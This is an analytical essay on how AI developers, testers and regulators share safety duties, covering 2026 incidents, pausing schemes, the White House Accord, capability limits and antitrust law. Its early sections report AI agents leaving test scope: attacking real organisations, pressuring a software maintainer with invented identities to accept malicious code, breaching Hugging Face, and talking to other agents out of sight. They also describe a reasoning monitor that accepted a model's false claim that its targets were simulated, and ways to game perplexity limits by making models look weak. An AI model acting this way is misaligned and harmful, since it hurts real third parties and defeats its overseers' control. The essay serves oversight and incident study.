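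Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of those six. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, for which Irregular was responsible.

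Either company could have found the fault by trying to reach the internet from a test machine or by watching the network traffic, but each had a reason to think these checks unnecessary. Anthropic had a partner whose job was to build the environment, and the models' instructions, which Anthropic wrote, described that environment as closed.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model fault, because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. It withdrew that judgement after further study. Claude Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that it was on the real internet and had explained it away. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to restrain, attacking much less often when researchers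 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Both explanations can be true. The incidents would not have happened on a closed network, as Anthropic notes, and a more careful model would have done little harm even on the open one. The third model, an internal one, stopped when it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it continued attacking. Partners therefore cannot count on the model to correct their mistakes.

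Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. Testers should also make sure that each task has a solution, since models given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's actions and end the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

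One of the practices addresses false assumptions: instructions should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The first wording still applies if the partner mistakenly leaves access open, but the second becomes false, and the model may then conclude that whatever it can reach must be part of the game.

These rules provide most of the missing feedback. But this account of the remedy comes from Anthropic itself, which has not published evidence on how well its partners follow the rules.

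### Two safeguards off at the same time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but without a misunderstanding about the network. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in a total of 122 runs. AISI ran the machines, wrote the tasks, and deliberately left the internet open so the models could download tools. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models and, because AISI is a trusted tester, let it switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

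AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst of these, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went beyond the intended scope. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one run in 35.

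Removing the developer's filters or opening the tester's network is fairly safe if the other safeguard is in place, but here both were missing. Two days after AISI discovered the incident, Anthropic wrote of its own tests that running models without these filters is safe only if the environment contains the models. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A joint rule could have required someone to approve removing both safeguards, and to approve it again for each new model.

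AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's network, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests. AISI is now adding it and requires testers to justify internet access. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

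AISI depends on the developers for its access. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern within the British government. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, ending a joint test removes its hazards but also the chance that the outside tester finds a flaw.

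### A warning that stopped inside OpenAI

In the OpenAI case in the same month, OpenAI alone held all the duties that Anthropic had divided with its testers. It supplied the models, ran the cybersecurity tests and operated the environment meant to contain the models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations, had no part in the tests, but OpenAI's agents went there to look for answers to tasks they could not solve.

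OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents through a shared system. On 5 July OpenAI's security staff began responding to an outage the agents had caused. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the system, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were on the internet again. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems.

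Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about strange activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with the intrusion the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. For about a week, neither company could combine the victim's records, held by Hugging Face, with the attackers' records, held by OpenAI.

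One team's early warning did not reach another team in the same company, even though no contract or trade secret prevented them from sharing it. A warning would probably have been even less likely to pass between companies. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitors knowing what happened.

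OpenAI has since made clearer who must respond to such alerts and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A joint project would need a similar rule that also lets one company's staff pause another company's work.

### The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to resolve unclear duties with a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a dangerous model to the public.

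In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The claim came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said the tests had used an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model in the tests. It then confirmed that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft maintained that a predecessor of the board had approved the wider release in early 2023.

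The companies have not published the board's rules, so it is hard to tell whether Microsoft broke one. Its staff may have thought that a small trial did not count as a release. A joint board needs to define which uses require its approval, for example any use by people outside the two companies. It also needs a way to enforce this. If Microsoft's engineers already have the model and can put it into Bing, they can do so without the board's approval. Nobody could skip the review by mistake if OpenAI handed over a working copy only after the board had agreed.

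### Models built by many organisations

Research consortia have to divide the same duties among many more partners. BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers, released the language model BLOOM in 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French state provided a supercomputer. Separate working groups handled data, training, evaluation and legal questions.

BLOOM's training data covered 46 human languages, but the paper that introduced the model included tests for social bias only in English and French. A volunteer project can test only what its members have the time and skills to test, and a gap between two working groups may be neither group's responsibility.

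BigScience controlled the use of BLOOM mainly through the model's licence, which forbids a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who distributes the model to impose the same limits. The licence also asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. So downstream companies have a duty to install repairs, but the licence does not oblige anyone to make them. BigScience was a research workshop with no legal existence. Its members went on to other work, and copies of BLOOM remain on computers they cannot access.

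OpenEuroLLM has a more formal structure. Twenty European universities, companies and computing centres began the project in February 2025 to build open language models for the EU's languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and the EU pays more than half of its budget of about €37 million. The partners promised that their models would comply with the EU's AI Act.

That law places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", the organisation that puts the model on the market under its own name. This helps because the partners have to settle who the provider is. But a provider that did not train the model or choose its data needs the other partners' records to meet those duties. It also needs the authority to hold back a release that nineteen partners are waiting for, and money to fix the model after the grant ends. The coordinator of a research grant does not automatically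 have any of these. A consortium could provide for all three in its founding agreement, before the model is finished and partners have an interest in defending it.

### When safeguards share a defect

Partners often add safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, but a common-cause failure can defeat them all at once. Suppose a model maker and a cloud host each install a filter that misses 10% of dangerous requests. Some of these misses may come from a shared defect, perhaps because both companies trained their filters on the same flawed examples. If that defect causes a fifth of each filter's misses, nearly three times as many dangerous requests get past both filters as would if the filters failed independently.

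| Cause of the misses | Requests that pass two filters | Requests that pass three filters |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| Shared defect causes a fifth of each filter's misses | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Shared defect causes all of them | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the shared defect lets through 2% of all requests, so no number of similar filters can bring the rate below 2%. Partners cannot detect this by testing their filters separately, since each misses 10% in every row. They have to send the same requests through all the filters and count how many pass every one.

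Research on language models gives some reason to expect shared defects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow. Neither study measured safety filters, so the percentages do not apply to the table.

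The 2026 incidents provide more direct evidence. All four of Anthropic's occurred in tests built by the same partner, so a testing company that served several developers could pass one mistake on to all of them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated. Other developers' models showed similar faults, though less prominently. The investigation did not measure how often two models fail on the same case, but a company that uses a rival's model to monitor its own may get a less independent check than it expects.

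Anthropic found an example of one fault disabling a second safeguard when it ran several monitors on the records of its three main incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyber filters of its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. This evidence is limited, because there were only three incidents and Anthropic designed some of these monitors after it knew what to look for. Still, partners would probably gain more from safeguards that rely on different evidence, such as a network alarm alongside a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, than from two companies' versions of the same monitor.

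## Agreeing on common rules, audits and pauses

Partners with good alarms and monitors can know that a system is dangerous and still carry on. To control a shared hazard, they have to agree beforehand on a rule for what each of them will do. The rule needs a threshold, such as a test result, that triggers a duty, such as delaying a release. Somebody must verify that members comply, and those that don't must face a sanction. The rule must also cover, or at least allow for, developers outside the group, since they could overtake the members during a pause.

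Company leaders began to discuss such rules openly in 2026. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Dario Amodei argued in September for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

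### When rivals hold back without enforcement

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the second of Fudenberg and Koh's two papers on AI races, examines whether profit-seeking companies could do this without a government. In its model, two companies choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed, and can restart after stopping. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. The companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits only when the more advanced one has gone beyond what safety research can handle.

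Companies that advance exactly as fast as safety research are "pacing". Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on the hazard that a race would create:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and no agreement to pace can last.
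- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last, but a policy of always racing cannot.

The factor 1 − *g* is the extra progress that racing brings. When both companies race, each gains only *α* − *β* from that progress, because its rival's advances reduce its profit. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, both prefer the race. If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up the whole benefit *α* of its own progress and stays safe only until the rival catches up. The hazard must therefore be greater before the leader will slow down alone.

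Suppose a month of full-speed work raises a company's profit by 4% and lowers its rival's by 3%, and each month of delay reduces the value of profits by 2%. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as the companies can advance, and that the hazard is constant once the leader has passed the safety threshold. The two cutoffs are then 0.5% and 2% a month.

| Hazard per month | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | What can last if progress is visible | Longest concealment at which pacing can last |
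|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5% | Racing only | None |
| 0.6% | 7% | Racing or pacing | 4 months |
| 0.8% | 9% | Racing or pacing | 14 months |
| 1% | 11% | Racing or pacing | 24 months |
| 2.5% | 26% | Pacing | Any length |

The first row is the most worrying for the public. The companies accept a 5% chance of ruin each year because they count only their own profits. People who share none of those profits might find a far smaller risk unacceptable, but in this model the companies would never restrain themselves to avoid that smaller risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also cared about the wider damage.

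In the middle rows, a consortium could help even without the power to punish. Each company paces as long as the other does and races if the other breaks the agreement, so the threat of a race deters violations. It is difficult, however, to get both companies to expect restraint from each other. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small loss is enough to make the leader race unless it believes that its rival will also pace.

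The companies also need to start early. If their technology is already far beyond what safety research can handle, they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race, even when they would have slowed down if the gap had been smaller.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies that pace can then move almost as fast as companies that race. In Gan's model, more productive safety research leads developers to speed up and lose part of the benefit. Pacing companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also speed up, but only as far as is safe. Even so, a race remains possible however close safety research comes to full speed.

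The last column of the table shows the effect of secrecy. In this version of the model, each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases an AI model, after a fixed delay. A company that breaks the agreement can race unseen until then. If the delay is a year and safety research moves at half speed, the company gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing too. Secrecy also makes a race a possible outcome at every level of hazard.

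Companies can therefore benefit from letting others see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", such as METR, which would follow a developer's research from inside and shorten the delay. But the conclusion depends on the companies agreeing about the danger. If one believes the hazard is 0.4% a month and the other believes it is 1%, the first will race whatever the evaluator reports. The model also has only two companies, whose managers know exactly how fast safety is advancing. With six companies and no agreed measure of safety, restraint would probably be harder to sustain.

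### Pausing together after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which dangerous test results trigger a pause across the industry. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
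4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only after they reach agreed safety thresholds.

For example, a new model might turn out to be able to copy itself onto other companies' computers without help. Its developer would stop training it and keep it off the market. The other developers would stop training models of similar ability but could keep selling their existing ones. These restrictions would last until, say, an independent team had shown that a new safeguard reliably prevents the copying.

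Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause, which differ mainly in what happens to a developer that doesn't pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. Only the legal version would cover developers that never agreed to take part, and it would apply only within the country that passed the law.

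If all the developers pause together, none of them loses ground in the race, which removes the strongest reason not to pause. But as Gan points out, a developer that secretly keeps working while the others comply still improves its chance of winning. The scheme is therefore most vulnerable during a pause, when an auditor needs to see what the developers' computers are doing as well as the results of the last test.

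A developer that expects a bad result could also undermine the first step, testing, by postponing the test, choosing an easier one, or making less effort to draw out the model's abilities. A common auditor would make this harder. It could also announce that a model had failed without naming the developer, so rivals would learn less about who is ahead.

Joint pauses also make false alarms more disruptive, because each one stops every developer. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and a test wrongly fails a harmless model 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm a year is then 71%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm a failure would reduce that chance to about 6%, but it would also delay the response to a real danger. Developers could restrict the model during the second test and extend the pause to everyone only if the model failed again.

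Alaga and Schuett think the scheme is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, above all the risk that an agreement among competitors to stop work would violate antitrust law.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

No group of developers has adopted a pausing scheme of this kind. The most prominent collective promise of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concerns controls and audits. US President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI.

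The two-page document commits each company to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should prevent models from breaking into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
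3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the accord, the signatories accepted that the measures might eventually become law and promised to carry them out whether or not they did.

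The Accord creates duties but has no threshold at which a company must stop. If an auditor reported that a company's controls didn't work, the company could still release its next model while it repaired them. The Accord also sets no penalties. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies decide how broad and deep their own oversight will be. This weakens the audit in particular, because if a company defines its controls narrowly, an honest auditor can confirm that they all work and still miss the main danger.

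At first the Accord had no deadlines either, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

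The commitment on boards is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any model. The dates are still useful because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor.

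Coverage is another gap. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement in 2025 but are not among the Accord's signatories. Neither is any foreign developer. On the other hand, the Accord includes Musk's company, which was not part of the FMF agreement. (The December statement lists it as SpaceX instead of xAI.)

### What audits can do while speed stays free

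Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose how much computing power it uses to train stronger models and still gains as much as before from getting ahead. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because a law that required controls and audits would still let each company decide how fast to move.

In Gan's model, audits can reduce risk only by getting companies to do more safety research or by making that research more productive. If every developer doubled the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 10%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. The drop would be larger, but racing developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 59%. Even a safety share of 25% would leave the risk at about 54%, compared with 47% under a common rule that delayed everyone by at most a year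 and required no additional safety research.

These figures leave out the direct effects of audits because, as Gan acknowledges, the model does not measure monitoring and oversight. Several of the year's accidents had little to do with the share of computing power spent on safety. Anthropic's models reached the internet because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had checked that the network was closed. An auditor could have found that fault by asking for proof that an attempt to connect had failed. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models got outside their test environments, and Mascellino connects the Accord's wording about hacking with these incidents.

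Audits may well reduce the number of accidents even if they don't slow anyone down. How much they help will depend on whether auditors can see raw test records and visit partners' facilities, and whether they have time to do both before a model is in use. Publishing the results would also help. Gan observes that the Accord does not require companies to do this, so rivals and the public may never learn which company's controls failed.

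An audit could also slow development if a bad result had consequences. The AI Futures Project's example, from which Gan takes the 75% figure, includes a "safety-case" system in which independent assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. The group put the probability of catastrophe under this system at about 40%. This figure is an illustrative judgement, but the example shows that the Accord would need to add a limit on each company's risk and someone outside the company who can enforce it.

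### A standards body run by the industry

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could supply some of the missing parts. It would set standards and test advanced models before release, so a failed test could become the trigger for delaying a release. As of early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning it and intended to run it without government oversight.

The body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation. US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. An AI authority without government backing would lack this outside check, and its membership would be voluntary, so a developer that failed a test could resign.

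The authority might still have some influence if large customers, insurers or governments bought only models that had passed its tests. A company would then lose business by leaving, and the authority would also influence developers who had never joined. But until buyers demand this, how strict the tests are would depend on what the three founders would accept for their own models.

The authority needs more than outside experts to be independent. If the founders fund it, appoint its directors and can change its rules, its staff will hesitate to block a founder's most important release of the year. Fixed funding for several years, a board drawn mostly from outside the industry and a requirement to publish every failed test would make them less likely to hesitate.

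### Limits on how capable models may become

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

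This resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the current limit in place of the safety threshold. To apply it, developers need to measure how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *n* words to which the model assigns the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

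If the model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model has a lower perplexity. (In practice, models predict fragments of words, so a fair comparison has to adjust for how each model divides the text.)

Perplexity has some advantages as a measure for setting limits in an agreement. An auditor can calculate it quickly, and the result is a single number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model's answers. Developers can also predict fairly well how it will fall as they train larger models, so they could tell in advance when they would reach a limit.

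Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but objected to perplexity as a measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

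A developer first trains a model to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming. The second stage can greatly improve the model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. If a rule prohibited perplexity below 8, a developer could stop the first stage at 8.1 and put all its additional computing power into the second. It would comply with the rule while its models became steadily more dangerous.

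Developers who cheated would also try to make their models look weak, whereas they normally want high test scores. They could submit a version that predicts ordinary text badly because later training specialised it for other work. An auditor would need access to the model at several stages of training to detect this.

It is also unclear how perplexity could measure a model's distance from human ability. Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even small models of the time predicted text better than people. Those models were still far worse than people at most work. A limit would therefore have to be set relative to older models, and people would still have to judge how dangerous each improvement was.

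A combination of measures would probably work better, such as perplexity, the total computing power used in both stages of training, and tests of dangerous abilities. A developer would have to stop at whichever limit it reached first. This would be harder to game but would give the companies more to argue about. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is encouraging in one respect, because one company answered the other's proposal within a week by publishing figures about its own models. However, the exchange did not commit either company to stopping at any particular limit.

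### How well companies kept earlier promises

The Accord had a predecessor in the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies. These included outside testing of models before release and protection of model weights against theft. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple the following year.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

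The study could credit only what companies made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but outsiders could not tell a company that kept its promise in secret from one that ignored it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. They also found some of the commitments too vague to assess easily. The Accord currently has both problems, though its external auditors could address the lack of verifiable disclosure by publishing their findings.

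For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for safer AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The table shows the December 2025 results in points, where a C is worth 2 and a D is worth 1.

| Company | In the Frontier Model Forum | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
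| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | No | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | No | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | Yes | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | 0.98 |

No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe, though individual grades may have changed in the institute's Summer 2026 edition. The institute also has its own position on the issue. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in *Statement* but insisted on practical solutions. The panel may therefore be stricter than one the industry had chosen, though this wouldn't explain why some companies did better than others.

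### Why members' better grades prove little

The four FMF members in the table average 2.04 points, and the four non-members average 1.07. Several explanations fit this gap at least as well as membership making companies safer.

Companies chose whether to join. Anthropic's founders made safety a stated aim when they started the company in 2021, two years before the FMF existed, so its high grade probably reflects that aim more than its membership. Three of the four non-members are Chinese companies, which work under different laws and may publish less of what the panel looked for. The non-members also differ from the members in size and in how long they have been building frontier models.

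Meta is an exception. It had belonged to the FMF for more than a year by the time of these grades and still scored slightly below xAI and Z.ai. Its grade shows that joining doesn't guarantee good practice, though one company's result can't prove that membership has no effect.

The design of the measures may also favour members. One of the 2023 commitments was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, so a company could earn credit for joining the FMF even if membership did not change what the company did. Both assessments also depend heavily on published documents, and a large part of the FMF's work is helping companies write such documents. A member could therefore improve its grade without making its models safer.

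Comparing each company before and after it joined the FMF would remove the effect of lasting differences between companies. The index doesn't allow this for current members, because its first edition appeared in December 2024, after they had all joined. If xAI or another non-member joined later, researchers could compare its grades with those of similar companies that stayed out. They would still need to know why it joined when it did, because a serious accident might lead a company both to join and to improve its safety.

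### Whether incumbents would write rules against newcomers

Common rules can also benefit the companies that write them. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The concern is reasonable because the cost of complying depends little on a company's size. An audit that costs $2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at a start-up that earns $10 million.

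Established companies could also choose requirements they already meet. A standards body run by three of them might demand a safety team of a hundred people, or forbid the release of model weights, which would hurt competitors that give their models away. Such a rule might have a real safety purpose too, so harm to competitors would not prove bad faith.

In the main scenario of Gan's economic model of the race, two developers carry a lower risk than three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find in their model that more competitors bring more danger. Incumbents could cite these results to argue that keeping rivals out improves safety, but in the same models the remaining companies still race too fast. Excluding newcomers without limiting the incumbents would give the incumbents most of the profit and leave much of the danger in place.

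Supporters of common rules can reply that a pause or capability limit would hold back the leading developers most. A start-up whose models are two years behind the frontier would not reach the limit and could use the time to catch up. Some arrangements are also more likely than others to exclude rivals. The Accord places duties only on the companies that signed it and doesn't keep anyone else out of a market. A standards authority would be more likely to exclude rivals, especially if governments required its approval.

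A rule's design can reduce the conflict. Its duties should depend on what a model can do, not on who built it, so that a small company is exempt unless its product is dangerous. The authority could charge for tests in proportion to revenue, give smaller developers and independent experts seats on its board, and allow appeals to a government agency. Wheeler's complaint about the Accord suggests that outsiders need to watch for leniency towards members as well as harshness towards rivals. A rule that had stopped a founder's own model would be one sign of good faith.

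## How competition law limits joint safety work

Rules that rivals write together can harm customers as well as newcomers. Suppose two AI companies have 30 million subscribers between them, and competition over their next models would lower the monthly price from $20 to $15. If they agree to release nothing new for six months and the price stays at $20, their subscribers pay $900 million more than they otherwise would. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the companies agreed because the new models were dangerous or because the delay was profitable. Competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law, therefore covers safety agreements, although legislators wrote it to stop cartels.

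### Illegal in themselves or judged by their effects

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds as illegal per se, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Companies cannot defend them by showing that they had a good purpose or did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it. EU law similarly separates restrictions of competition "by object" from those "by effect", but it lets companies argue that either kind brings benefits that outweigh the harm.

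A developer that decides alone to delay a model does not violate Section 1, which applies only to agreements. If developers agree to a delay, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can sue. Customers can recover three times their losses, which in the example would be $2.7 billion.

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation under the rule of reason. The legal risk grows the more an agreement limits what its members may sell, so it is lowest for sharing information about a flaw and highest for an agreed pause.

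### Sharing a flaw

If one company tells another about a jailbreak, a competition authority would mainly ask whether the message also helped the companies avoid competing, for instance by revealing prices or release dates. Felstead notes that exchanging such facts can weaken competition even without a formal agreement.

The Justice Department considered a similar exchange in 2000, when the Electric Power Research Institute asked whether energy companies could share information about cyberattacks. The department did not object, as long as participants discussed only security and not prices, purchasing or future products. AI developers would find it harder to avoid discussing future products, because a warning that an unreleased model can design a pathogen also reveals what a future product can do. Reporting a flaw in a model already on sale therefore carries less legal risk.

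A company can lower the competition-law risk of sharing a report by leaving out release dates and general test scores, and by sending it only to safety staff. An independent intermediary can check that the report contains no commercial information. The Frontier Model Forum's rules on confidentiality and permitted uses serve the same purpose.

US law already protects some of these exchanges. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from the antitrust laws. The exemption would probably cover a report about hackers trying to steal a model's weights. It would not cover the pathogen warning, which is about what the model can do rather than an attack on a computer system.

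### Joint testing

A competition authority assessing joint tests would ask whether the partners need each other to do the work, what they learn about each other's plans, and whether each remains free to release what it likes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which Congress passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, favours joint research and testing by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the authorities are also liable only for the actual loss, instead of three times as much.

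Felstead argues that the Act would probably cover joint methods for attacking models and shared measures of robustness. The text supports this, because the list of protected activities includes systematic study and the exchange of research information. The list also includes the "testing of models", though Congress had physical models in mind.

The Act protects companies only when they make or carry out a contract, so it doesn't cover two engineers who compare notes by telephone. It also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign a contract to test each other's models, but a clause that neither would release a model until the other was satisfied would fall outside the Act.

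The EU's Regulation 2023/1066 exempts joint research by competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25% and all of them have full access to the results. The exemption does not apply if they limit one another's sales. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together would probably exceed 25% of any market for AI assistants. Their agreement could still be legal, but they would have to judge for themselves whether its benefits justified it, and defend that judgement if the European Commission disagreed.

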